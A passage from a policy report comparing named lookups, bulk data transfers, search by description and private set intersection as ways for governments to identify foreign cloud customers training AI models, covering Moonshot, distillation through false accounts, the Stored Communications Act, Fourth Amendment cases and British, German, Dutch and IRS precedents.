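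A cloud scheme could also include an urgent route with a shorter deadline. In this table, the two-day deadline and the data feeds are hypothetical, and the operations are those of a customer with 758 chips.

| Arrangement | Longest wait for the information | Operations in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup on FinCEN's cycle | 28 days | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| Bulk file every 30 days | 30 days, then review | 7.9 × 10²³ |
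| Urgent lookup | 2 days | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Daily data feed | 1 day, then review | 2.6 × 10²² |

For a new customer, a monthly bulk file is no faster than FinCEN's cycle. If Pellworth opens its account the day after a provider sends its file, the government won't learn of it for a month. A daily feed removes that wait but not the queue for review. At 300 reviews a month, analysts would need about six months to review 1,844 flags, even if no new ones arrived. If the rule flags Pellworth on its first day and analysts review flags in random order, the chance that they reach it within its ninety days is about 49%. Reviewing new and large customers first would help more than making the feed faster.

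Once an agency has a customer's name, an urgent lookup could be almost as quick as a daily feed, because each large provider could search its accounts in hours if it had prepared for such requests. A daily feed is faster only for customers whom nobody has named yet, and only if an analyst notices them.

Customers can react much faster than a fortnightly cycle. By 12 November 2026, Chinese AI companies were hurrying to reserve Nvidia capacity because they feared new American limits, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). BIS filed its rule four days later. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre the week the government announced the rule, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.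 These companies were responding to public news, whereas section 314(a) requests are secret. But if word of a request leaked, 28 days would give its subject ample time to move.

### Four recent cases

Each of these cases involves at least one company whose name officials could have sent to providers.

| Case | Who noticed | Was a name known? | Which data would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand | A White House official made it public | Yes | The Thai operator's records of who used its chips |
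| Moonshot's planned rental in Indonesia | Journalists reported it | Yes | The contract or reservation |
| Moonshot's alleged rental inside China | Journalists found documents | Yes | The Chinese provider's contract |
| Mass distillation through false accounts | The AI companies themselves | Yes, but not on the accounts | Payment methods, network addresses, timing and the requests themselves |

The cases are a poor guide to how many threats are known by name, because they include only companies that someone has noticed. Reporters can write about Moonshot because it is famous and publishes its AI models, but a company like Pellworth that trains in secret and goes unnoticed cannot appear in such a table. The cases are more useful for estimating the other parts of the calculation, especially coverage and the chance of a match.

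#### Moonshot in Thailand

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an AI model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then accused the company of using chips that the United States bars it from buying. In a post quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

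Kratsios did not name the party in Thailand. If that party's records listed Moonshot as a user, a lookup that reached it would have produced a match. If the records listed only an intermediary, both the lookup and a bulk file with the same fields would have missed Moonshot. The November export rule covers both direct and indirect access, which gives operators a reason to find out who is behind an intermediary and would improve the records that both methods depend on.

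The timing of the government's own inquiry suggests that it had no ready overview of such customers. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies reached Nvidia chips abroad only a few days after Kratsios's post. They were compiling one list of countries from which smugglers move chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely, but neither was a list of customers. Regular data from operators in Thailand and Malaysia would have given BIS a head start, though BIS would have needed some way to make foreign companies supply the data.

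Finding the rental would not necessarily have let anyone stop it. Stanciuc describes remote rental abroad as legal at the time, while Kratsios said Moonshot had broken the export rules. BIS's November rule addresses the legality of earlier arrangements of this kind, but Morrison Foerster calls its assertions "contestable". The rule came almost four months after the accusation. Officials needed much longer to settle the law than they would have needed to look up a customer they already suspected.

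#### Moonshot elsewhere

Other reports in November 2026 described Moonshot looking for chips in several countries. It was reportedly seeking capacity from European "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A report four days later described documents showing a deal for 32 servers in China with Nvidia's banned B300 chips. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, attributes the report to Bloomberg. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server held the usual eight chips, the deal was for 256 chips, about an eighth of Pellworth's order.

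Moonshot was linked to providers in Thailand, Indonesia, Europe and China within about four months. Officials could have sent its name to the three largest American cloud companies throughout that time and might have received no match. A Chinese provider would neither answer an American lookup nor send its customer files to an American agency. In the example, the scheme covers 90% of threats because it covers 90% of customers, but a company that expects trouble in one part of the market will move to another. Neither method makes up for missing coverage, and when half the threats are outside the scheme, the lookup finds six and a month of reviews finds four.

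The Indonesian deal is the easiest of the Moonshot cases for a lookup to find. A $150 million contract with a named company had been negotiated before Moonshot could use the chips, so a search that included reservations and pending contracts could have caught it early. FinCEN's searches cover accounts and past transactions, so a lookup under the same rules would have missed it. The deal fell through without any lookup, because Moonshot heard about the new rule.

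#### False accounts at AI companies

The clearest evidence on false identities comes from services that sell access to AI models, rather than from cloud providers. Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and legitimate, but American AI companies forbid competitors to use their models this way. A company that distils a rival's model buys answers from that rival instead of renting chips, but it does so through ordinary customer accounts, which contain much the same details as cloud accounts.

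Three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, does not sell access to it in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these customers had reason to hide who they were. They used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers.

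A lookup for "DeepSeek" on the day the accounts opened would probably have found nothing. Anthropic identified the companies from other evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Technical details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. A lookup that included employees' names might have found some of Moonshot's accounts, but only if Anthropic had searched those technical details as well as its account records.

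A bulk file of customer records would have shown part of the pattern. Software could group accounts that share a payment method or a network address, and 20,000 linked accounts would be hard to miss. But Anthropic also relied on the volume, structure and subject of the requests to detect the pattern. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many of them may have looked unremarkable on their own. A government would need the contents of customers' requests to see the same evidence, and collecting those is far more intrusive than collecting names and chip-hours. A chip-rental company usually cannot see the equivalent information.

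MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, shows how little time there can be to respond. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An answer that took 28 days would have described a campaign that had since changed. Anthropic could follow the change as it happened because it was monitoring its own service continuously.

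Anthropic supports export controls and competes with these companies, so its account serves its interests, but others have made similar allegations. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The September 2026 advisory accuses all three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign began by late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic published its findings. Any method that required an accusation first would have started after most of that period had passed.

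The advisory also says the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests across several providers and platforms, and some intermediaries automatically disguised details about the user, so no single company could solve the problem. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. They also want AI developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries to compare what they see. This approach is closer to a search by description than to a lookup, and the companies would share these signals without first sending the government a full customer file.

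Even a correct name was of limited use in this case, because Moonshot's accounts were under other names. Anthropic publicly identified the company in February 2026, but according to the advisory, Moonshot still drew significant data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newer AI models, to train Kimi K3, which it released in July.

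## Privacy and legal objections in the cloud consultations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what service providers may disclose about their customers, so a provider that knows who its customer is may still have no right to tell the government. The Act became the basis for the main legal objection to the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal to make cloud providers report foreign customers training large AI models. The comments Commerce received in April 2024 come from interested parties. Trade associations represent companies that would have to collect the data and might lose customers over it, and the civil liberties groups that replied campaign against this kind of government access. Their forecasts of lost business and easy evasion therefore deserve some caution. Their legal arguments are easier to judge because anyone can compare them with the statute.

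### The Stored Communications Act argument

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act as part of a wider law on wiretaps and the tracing of communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) describes a general ban on sharing customers' stored communications, with exceptions such as when the government compels disclosure. The Act also protects records about the customer, such as a name or means of payment, and this protection is the one that matters for cloud reporting.

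The conflict with the draft rule was set out by Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, and Salgado had prosecuted computer crime before running Google's dealings with law enforcement. Six days later the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a non-profit that works on online privacy, put the argument to Commerce in more detail:

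1. The Act covers any "remote computing service", which it defines as offering computer storage or processing to the public over an electronic communications system.
2. Commerce's draft defined cloud infrastructure as a service providing processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources. The definitions are so similar that most cloud providers will fit both.
3. To make such a provider disclose a customer's name, address or means of payment, a government body needs a subpoena, court order or warrant, unless an exception applies. For records of the customer's IP addresses, a subpoena may not be enough.
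4. The exceptions don't fit. The customer has not consented, and the emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
5. A general reporting rule is not a subpoena, an order or a warrant, so a provider that obeyed the rule would break the Act.

Commerce had based the draft on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1970s law that lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Salgado and Litt answer that courts normally give a specific, later statute priority over a general, earlier one. Congress did not add an exception for declared emergencies to the Stored Communications Act, and neither an executive order nor a regulation can override a statute.

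The Center accepts that officials can get subscriber details once they have opened an investigation. They can use a subpoena in a criminal investigation, an administrative subpoena where one is available, or a national security letter in an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. An FBI agent with an open case on Pellworth's parent could therefore demand the account details from the provider, but a rule requiring providers to report large training runs would not permit the provider to give them to the government.

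Other commenters made the same point, some more strongly than others. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) called the conflict direct. Eleven trade associations, in a joint letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), asked only that the government clarify how the rule and the Act fit together and move the AI reports into a separate rule. These opinions are not independent, because the Center cites Salgado and Litt, and several associations both signed the letter and filed their own comments. But the argument seems sound, since it depends on two published definitions and a short list of exceptions.

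Industry's other legal objections are less convincing. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) argued that logging foreign customers' IP addresses would require an illegal "pen register", a device that records who contacts whom. But providers already log IP addresses for security, and the pen-register law has exceptions for preventing abuse of a service and for users who consent. The CCIA argued that emergency powers cover only transactions with a foreign element, while a provider can identify foreign customers only by checking all customers, including Americans. This fairly describes the burden, though a court might consider checks on Americans necessary to regulate foreigners.

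The same limits probably protect people who use AI models over the internet. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that companies hosting the models are service providers under the Act and that the government needs a warrant to obtain users' prompts. Officials who wanted AI developers to report distillation through false accounts would therefore face stricter legal limits, because some of the evidence is in the prompts.

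### The government's reasons and its best reply

Commerce wanted records on foreign accounts to protect national security and stop foreigners from using American cloud services for hacking. The practical case for a reporting rule is strong because investigators cannot subpoena the records of customers they don't know about. If the law always required an investigation first, they would miss most unknown threats.

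That case does not resolve the legal objection, which Commerce did not address. Salgado and Litt found no acknowledgement of the conflict in the draft or the explanation published with it. Commerce never had to respond to the comments because no final rule followed.

The best available reply is consent. The Act allows a provider to disclose a customer's records if the customer agrees, so a revised rule could forbid providers to sell very large amounts of computing to anyone who refuses. Customers who rent thousands of chips already negotiate their contracts, so a consent clause would be easy to add. A court might doubt that consent is real when the government has made it a condition of every such sale. Lu (2025) argues in the law journal article *Compute Monitoring* that terms of service count as voluntary consent only if they are specific and clear enough. Her argument concerns the Fourth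 Amendment, but a vague clause would be risky under the Act too.

Consent may also explain why the 2026 export rules face fewer obstacles. An operator that asks BIS for a licence to serve Pellworth must identify Pellworth, but Pellworth has a reason to agree to the disclosure because it wants the operator to get the licence.

The government could also argue that some providers fall outside the Act, which covers services offered "to the public". A company that builds a data centre for a single tenant under a private contract may not be offering such a service. This argument would help with some of the largest training runs, but not with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell to almost anyone.

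### Why a named lookup has the same problem

A named lookup discloses far less than a full report, but the Act does not exempt small disclosures. The Global Network Initiative quotes the passage that forbids giving the government information "pertaining to a subscriber or customer" without legal process. A provider that ticks a box beside Pellworth's name tells the government that Pellworth is its customer, which on an ordinary reading is information pertaining to a customer.

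Banks can answer FinCEN's requests because the Right to Financial Privacy Act exempts required reports, and FinCEN's rule treats each reply as a required report. Congress authorised that rule in section 314(a), which required the Treasury to write rules for sharing information about suspected terrorists and money launderers. The arrangement therefore needs both a statute that authorises the lookups and a privacy law with an exemption that covers them, and cloud computing has neither.

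Congress could pass one law that authorises lookups to cloud providers and adds an exception to the Stored Communications Act for the replies. The exception would be as narrow as FinCEN's practice if it covered only the confirmation of a match. Officials who wanted payment records or chip-hours would still need a subpoena or court order.

Officials could also approximate a lookup under current law by sending every large provider the same subpoena for subscriber details on the named company. This would be impractical with 13,000 banks, but a dozen subpoenas would be manageable, and Commerce has subpoena power in its export investigations. A provider could object that the agency had no particular reason to think the company was its customer, and it is hard to say how often a court would agree.

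Secrecy would be harder to arrange for lookup requests to cloud providers. Banks must keep every FinCEN request secret from the customer, but under the Stored Communications Act, a court must first find that certain conditions justify secrecy. In a 2025 case, a district court let the government decide for itself which of its subpoenas to the social media company X would be secret. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision, according to *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order*. Unless Congress wrote secrecy into a lookup law, officials would need a court order to stop a dozen providers from warning Pellworth.

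### The Cloud Security Act

On 26 June 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, announced the Cloud Security Act, which is now before Congress. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report to Commerce any suspected misuse of their services by customers associated with American adversaries (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). According to the announcement, companies generally cannot disclose customers' records or content to the government at present and take a legal risk if they flag suspicious behaviour. The two sponsors, who support more reporting, thus accept the main point that critics made against the 2024 draft.

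The official entry for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) shows that the bill, H.R. 9546, was introduced on 30 June and sent to the Judiciary Committee. The entry, dated 6 July, records no later step. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The entry also lists the Stored Communications Act's exceptions for both the contents of communications and customer records, so the new permission may cover more than account details.

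The bill would allow providers to report suspected misuse but would not require them to. Pellworth's provider could report a doubtful story about drug discovery, but it would first have to become suspicious and then choose to accuse a paying customer. The bill also would not create a process for government lookup requests. A provider might argue that a name on a government list was enough to make it suspect misuse, and that the new exception therefore let it reply to such a request, but the sponsors' announcement does not mention requests from the government.

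An earlier draft by Gottheimer was much stricter. U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), dated 11 January, would have Commerce require providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to notify the intelligence agencies and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, when an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" was using their services. The draft does not mention the Stored Communications Act. If enacted, it would have a better claim to override the Act than emergency powers do, because it would be a later and more specific statute, but providers would probably want Congress to state the override explicitly. In the June announcement, Moolenaar says the new bill will "require" companies to verify their users, which sounds more like the January draft than a bill about voluntary reports.

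### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment distinguishes less than one might expect between targeted lookups and bulk transfers. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose its protection for information they have given to a company, including bank records and the phone numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been. The Court held that those records are far more revealing and that people who carry phones do not really choose to share them.

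On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to a search of many people's data in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant that made Google produce anonymised locations for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union over one hour. The police narrowed the list in stages until Google named three users. The Court held that obtaining Chatrie's location was a search, even though the data covered only a short time. The vote was 6–3 (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*). The Court left lower courts to decide whether such a warrant meets the probable cause and particularity requirements (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*).

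Most cloud customer data is more like bank records than records of a person's movements, a distinction drawn in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. A company's name, card number and monthly chip-hours reveal little about anyone's private life. The log of IP addresses is different, because two years of timestamped logins can roughly show where a person has been working. A bulk file containing such logs for thousands of individuals would invite a legal challenge, while a reply confirming that a company is a customer probably would not. The size of the file also matters, as it did to the Texas judge who blocked FinCEN's $200 cash reports. A file limited to customers with hundreds of advanced chips would be easier to defend than one covering every customer.

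Lookups have a constitutional weakness of their own because they require a company to search. Lu draws on cases about images of child abuse, which American platforms must report if they find them but need not look for. Several appeals courts have held that a platform searching under those rules acts on its own behalf, so the Fourth Amendment does not apply to its searches. Lu thinks the 2024 draft would have passed the same test, since it covered training runs that a provider knew about and did not require the provider to monitor customers. A mandatory lookup would probably fail the test, and the provider would then count as the government's agent.

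This may not matter if the provider searches only its own account records, in which customers can expect little constitutional privacy. It would matter if officials asked which customers were training a certain kind of model and the provider had to examine files or break encryption to find out. Lu considers it permissible to report objective figures such as processing power and training time, but sees reporting the contents of customers' work as a serious problem.

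Pellworth, a Singapore company with no American presence, might have no Fourth Amendment rights, but the American customers in a bulk file would. The commenters read the Stored Communications Act as protecting foreign customers too, which is one reason the Act is the larger obstacle to both methods.

### Who loses privacy under each method

The figures in this table come from the worked example, in which agencies know 20 names and the scheme covers 180,000 customers.

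| | Named lookup | Bulk transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose details reach the government | About 47, of whom 36 are false matches | 180,000 |
| Suspicion beforehand | An agency suspects the named subject, but not the false matches | None for nearly all customers |
| Who learns whom the government suspects | Every provider that receives the list | Officials, unless they ask providers for more |
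| How long the data lasts | FinCEN's rule sets no date for providers to delete the names | Depends on the programme; TSA deletes cleared passengers after seven days |

The lookup harms far fewer people than bulk transfer does. It would also be easier to keep narrow than TSA's passenger screening was, because any new use would require a new request, and providers could object.

Breadth was also the main privacy complaint about the 2024 reports, which were supposed to depend on a trigger. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that the draft covered models that "could" help with malicious activity, including disinformation and social engineering, and that almost any system able to write convincing text might qualify. The SIIA made a similar point about training runs that "could result" in such a model, and warned that irrelevant reports might overwhelm BIS. Commerce meant to add technical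 limits later, so both groups may have overstated how much the reporting requirement would eventually cover. Still, a trigger as broad as the draft's wording would have produced something close to bulk transfer.

A lookup can be worse than bulk transfer for the people on the list, because the government has to disclose its suspicions to every provider before anyone has proved them. With bulk transfer, those suspicions stay within the government. Disclosure is more awkward in cloud computing than in banking because Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, so a list of suspected AI developers would show them which of their rivals were under investigation. If foreign resellers also had to search their records, a copy of the list might reach the government that the subject works for.

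A cloud provider that was free to act on a lookup request, as banks are, might cancel a customer's reservation for scarce chips as a precaution. If the customer was a start-up in Shenzhen whose name merely resembled the suspect's, it would lose months of work and might never learn why. Limiting the provider's reply to a bare confirmation would not prevent this.

Bulk transfer can also harm people whose names resemble a suspect's, since officials will search the file for names on their own lists. Those mistakes stay within the government, so a procedure like the one for airline passengers could correct them. But one theft of the file would expose every customer in it, while a thief who broke into a lookup system would get a short list of names and matches.

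### The identity records that both methods need

Much of the harm to privacy arises before anyone sends a request or a file, because both methods rely on identity records that are sensitive whether or not the government sees them.

The Center did not object under the Stored Communications Act to this half of the 2024 draft, because the records would stay with the provider, but it worried about what they would contain. To apply the rule only to foreigners, a provider would have to establish which customers were American. A driving licence does not prove that, since foreign visitors can get one, so the provider would end up asking for passports, green cards or birth certificates, and would probably keep copies to show an auditor. The Center wanted Commerce to make providers destroy these documents promptly after checking them. For foreign customers, it asked that providers keep fewer details,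 and for less time than the draft's two years after an account closes.

The Global Network Initiative expected such collections of customer records to attract both hackers and government orders. CCIA added that foreign governments might demand the records from providers or resellers, or copy the rule to identify dissidents and journalists. Several commenters also predicted trouble with the European Union. EU data protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and the EU's data transfer agreement with the United States depends on American privacy safeguards. These risks are plausible, but no commenter estimated how likely they were.

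The records might also be false. CCIA quoted a presidential advisory committee's warning that identity rules would enlarge the market for stolen identities, which would harm some people who had never rented a server. SIIA estimated that the identity checks would cost $2.5 billion a year, assuming that cloud providers would spend the same share of revenue as American banks, about 5.2%. That assumption is weak because cloud providers would have a quite different mix of customers and carry out quite different checks.

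A provider that holds less data has less to disclose. Pfefferkorn recalls that warrants for location data on everyone near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of all the American warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored that data and could no longer comply. A cloud provider legally required to keep identity records could not protect its customers this way, so the rule itself would have to limit disclosure.

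The most useful limit is one based on how much computing a customer rents. The 2024 draft would have required identity checks on foreign customers however little they rented, which is why the comments mention journalists, dissidents and small charities. Few of them rent hundreds of AI chips. If full checks began only at that level, as Egan and Heim's threshold proposal implies, nearly all the records would concern companies, and the government could still use either method to find a customer the size of Pellworth. The eleven associations preferred to limit the AI reports to countries of concern. That would also spare most foreign customers, but it would miss Pellworth, at least until someone discovered that its parent was in Shenzhen.

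## Trials of search by description and encrypted matching

Governments have tried search by description and encrypted matching, so far mostly with bank data, as ways to disclose less than a named lookup or a bulk transfer does. Encrypted matching lets a government and a company find the entries their lists share without either reading the rest of the other's list.

### Britain's search of benefit claimants' accounts

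The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) make banks search for benefit payments that may be wrong. Overpaid benefits cost the government £9.5 billion in 2024–25, according to DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026). Some claimants have more savings than the rules allow or spend too long abroad. Their banks often hold the evidence, and DWP has no other timely way to find out.

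DWP starts a search by sending a bank a notice that sets out the criteria. The bank picks out the accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit, or Employment and Support Allowance, along with other accounts in the same holder's name. It then applies the criteria, which might include total savings above £16,000, the upper limit for Universal Credit. For each match, the bank sends DWP the account number, the holder's name and date of birth, and how the account met the criteria. A notice can require this once, or regularly for up to a year.

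The Act bars DWP from giving banks personal data, so officials cannot use a notice to ask about a named claimant. This protects claimants from their banks, but it means the bank doesn't know who is claiming. It may therefore report a landlord who receives a tenant's rent directly from DWP, or a relative who manages somebody else's claim. If the benefit goes into a joint account, the bank may report both holders' other accounts too. The Child Poverty Action Group's guide *Benefits banks DWP eligibility verification* calls such reports inevitable because banks have to trawl through their accounts. DWP must compare the replies with its own records and destroy anything irrelevant. A cloud search for customers with more than 1,000 chips would have a similar problem with resellers, who rent chips on behalf of others.

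The Act and the code limit the searches. A bank may not send details of transactions, and faces a penalty if it does. DWP may not ask for data more than a year old, except the date an account began to meet the criteria. A senior civil servant must approve each notice after a written assessment of whether it is necessary and proportionate. DWP's staff cannot stop a benefit because of a match alone. They must consider what else they know, for instance that the savings came from a compensation payment that the rules disregard. An independent reviewer will report every year on whether DWP and the banks obeyed the rules and whether the searches helped find incorrect payments.

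DWP's *Third party data impact assessment* (2023) proposed an earlier, broader version of the power, which would have covered any third parties the government designated, beginning with banks. The 2025 Act covers only institutions that take deposits or issue electronic money, and ministers need the approval of both Houses of Parliament to extend it to another benefit.

Critics still think the power is too wide. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Public Authorities Fraud Error and Recovery Bill* (2025) calls it mass financial surveillance, because banks must search everybody's accounts to find the ones that receive benefits. That describes the search fairly, though banks would never report most of those accounts to DWP. CPAG's *PAFER Bill report stage briefing* (2025) focuses more on what happens after a match. It predicts that more families will be investigated, and warns of destitution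 if DWP wrongly suspends their benefits. How often that happens will depend on how many matches are wrong and how carefully DWP's staff check them.

Parliament passed the Act with little evidence on either point. In February 2025 Daniel Cichocki, a witness for the banking industry, told MPs that banks had not yet analysed how many of their customers would fit the criteria (Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Second sitting) Debate* (2025)). The opposition proposed a clause that would have made ministers publish the results of any pilots with banks (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 5* (2025)). The projected savings are also unclear. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Public Authorities Fraud and Recovery Bill*, an official review of the government's impact assessment, gives a net value of £1,890 million, but that figure covers the whole bill. DWP had promised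 to estimate later what the bank searches would cost businesses. In January 2026 a minister said that DWP would update the assessment within 12 months of the Act becoming law (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)).

Better evidence should come from the "Test and Learn" period, when DWP uses the power with a small number of banks and adjusts the criteria to reduce false positives. A few banks could be enough for a good test because, according to *Letter from Baroness Sherlock to Lord Sikka*, 15 large banks receive 97% of the relevant payments. The first independent review will cover the power's first 12 months, which end in 2027.

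Until then, Dutch figures give some idea of how fixed criteria compare with human judgement. Companies in the Netherlands report a transaction to the country's financial intelligence unit either because it exceeds a threshold, such as a card payment of more than €15,000, or because they suspect a crime. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026), thresholds produced 60% of the roughly 3 million reports in 2025, but only about 13% of the 92,043 transactions that the unit declared suspicious. A transaction reported because a company suspected a crime was therefore about ten times as likely to be declared suspicious as one reported because of a threshold, although some of the 92,043 may have been reported in earlier years.

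A criterion can do better than this if it matches a legal limit. Universal Credit has a savings limit, for example, and a claimant with £20,000 in the bank is usually over it. Most cloud customers face no such limit and may legally rent 2,000 chips for as long as they can pay.

### Coinbase and the width of a description

The IRS, the US tax authority, can search by description with a "John Doe" summons when it doesn't know the names of the taxpayers it wants to investigate. It needs a court's permission to serve one. In November 2016 the government asked for permission to serve one on Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange.

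The IRS's first request covered almost all of Coinbase's customers. It applied to Americans who had made any cryptocurrency transaction from 2013 to 2015, and Coinbase claimed to have served 5.9 million customers, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS summons of Coinbase records*. Coinbase refused to comply. The IRS then limited its request to customers who had bought, sold, sent or received at least $20,000 worth in a single year, counting each type of transaction separately. Coinbase said this covered 14,355 account holders and 8.9 million transactions. That is about one in 410 of its claimed customers, with an average of 620 transactions per account holder.

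The IRS made this cut itself while the case was in progress (Tax Notes' *Court Grants Partial Enforcement of IRS Summons Issued to Coinbase*). In November 2017, the court limited the types of record. It declined to make Coinbase hand over account-opening documents, identity checks and agreements about third-party access for every account, but suggested that the IRS could ask for more where necessary (Proskauer's *US Court Orders Coinbase to Share Information About Account Holders*). Steptoe's *Coinbase John Doe Summons* (2018) puts the final number of customers at about 13,000. The dispute had lasted a year, whereas Pellworth would have finished its job in ninety days.

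In July 2017 the judge let an anonymous customer join the case and criticised the government's reasoning (Roberts (2017), *Judge Blasts IRS Over Bitcoin Probe, Lets Coinbase Customer Fight Summons*). A customer's later filing, in Tax Notes' *Coinbase Customer Opposes IRS Summons Enforcement*, quotes the judge's main objection. If it were enough to justify a summons that some cryptocurrency users probably underpaid their taxes, the IRS could demand the records of every bank customer in the country, because people in general underreport what they owe.

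This suggests testing a cloud search by whether its description gives officials a reason to look at the customers it matches rather than others. "Customers who rent advanced chips" describes people who could train a dangerous model, just as "people with bank accounts" describes people who could evade tax. Adding logins from an embargoed country and an undisclosed parent company at least provides such a reason.

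The number of matches is a second check. A description as selective as the narrowed Coinbase summons would return about 440 of the 180,000 cloud customers in the earlier worked example, compared with about 1,844 for the detection rule used there. No particular percentage separates a search from a bulk transfer, because the amount of data sent about each customer and the frequency of transfers also matter. Coinbase had to disclose years of activity in response to a single demand, while British banks send a few lines per match under notices that can repeat for a year. If officials receive data on the same loosely defined group of customers every month and keep it for later searches, they are running a bulk transfer, even if each request contains criteria.

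### Queries the bank cannot see

Germany hides the government's queries from banks without using encrypted matching. Section 24c of the German Banking Act makes each bank keep a file of its accounts, with the names of the holders, authorised users and beneficial owners. The financial supervisor, BaFin, can search the file automatically, and the bank must set up its systems so that it doesn't learn of the searches. The file contains no balances or payments, so a result, like a FinCEN match, shows only which bank to ask for more information.

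This removes the risk that a bank will warn a customer or close the account, and officials don't have to wait for the bank's staff. It probably also encourages officials to search more. The Netherlands has a portal for bank data too, and FIU-the Netherlands used it 4,434 times in 2025. In fiscal year 2025, the American agencies that use section 314(a) named a total of 6,883 subjects, in a country with about 19 times as many people. The comparison is rough, since one use of the portal may not correspond to one person.

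Most of the Dutch unit's output still concerns people investigators already know about. Of the 15,068 case files it shared in 2025, 12,143 came from matching its reports with lists of registered suspects. The unit says these files regularly reveal assets or contacts that investigators had missed.

Hiding the query from a bank also removes a safeguard, because the bank cannot notice if the list has 50,000 names on it or includes a journalist. The bank and its customers have to trust the agency.

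### How private set intersection works

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. One version works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order, so (x³)⁵ and (x⁵)³ are both x¹⁵. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (Li, Ranbaduge and Ng, 2024) describes how two parties can use this to mask their lists.

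Suppose the government suspects customers 2 and 3, and a provider has customers 2, 4 and 6. They agree to calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The government chooses 3 as its secret exponent and the provider chooses 5.

1. The government raises its entries to the power 3. From 2 it gets 8, and from 3 it gets 27, which leaves 4. It sends 8 and 4 to the provider.
2. The provider raises these to the power 5, gets 16 and 12, and returns them in the same order.
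3. The provider also raises its own entries to the power 5, which gives 9, 12 and 2. It shuffles them and sends them to the government.
4. The government raises those three numbers to the power 3 and gets 16, 3 and 8.

| | Government's list | Provider's list |
|---|---|---|
| Original entries | 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 |
| After the owner's exponent | 8, 4 | 9, 12, 2 |
| After both exponents | 16, 12 | 16, 3, 8 |

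Only 16 appears in both final lists. The government knows that it came from its own entry 2, so customer 2 is a match. The 3 in the provider's final list is the encrypted value of customer 4, not suspect 3. Without the other side's exponent, the government cannot recover customers 4 and 6 and the provider cannot read the government's list, although each learns the length of the other's list.

Numbers this small can't keep the list secret. If the provider found out that 8 stood for customer 2, it could try exponents until it found that 3 works, then decode the rest of the list. Real systems use numbers far too large for trial and error. The encrypted search that Australia developed for its banks, for example, works with a set of more than 2²⁵² values.

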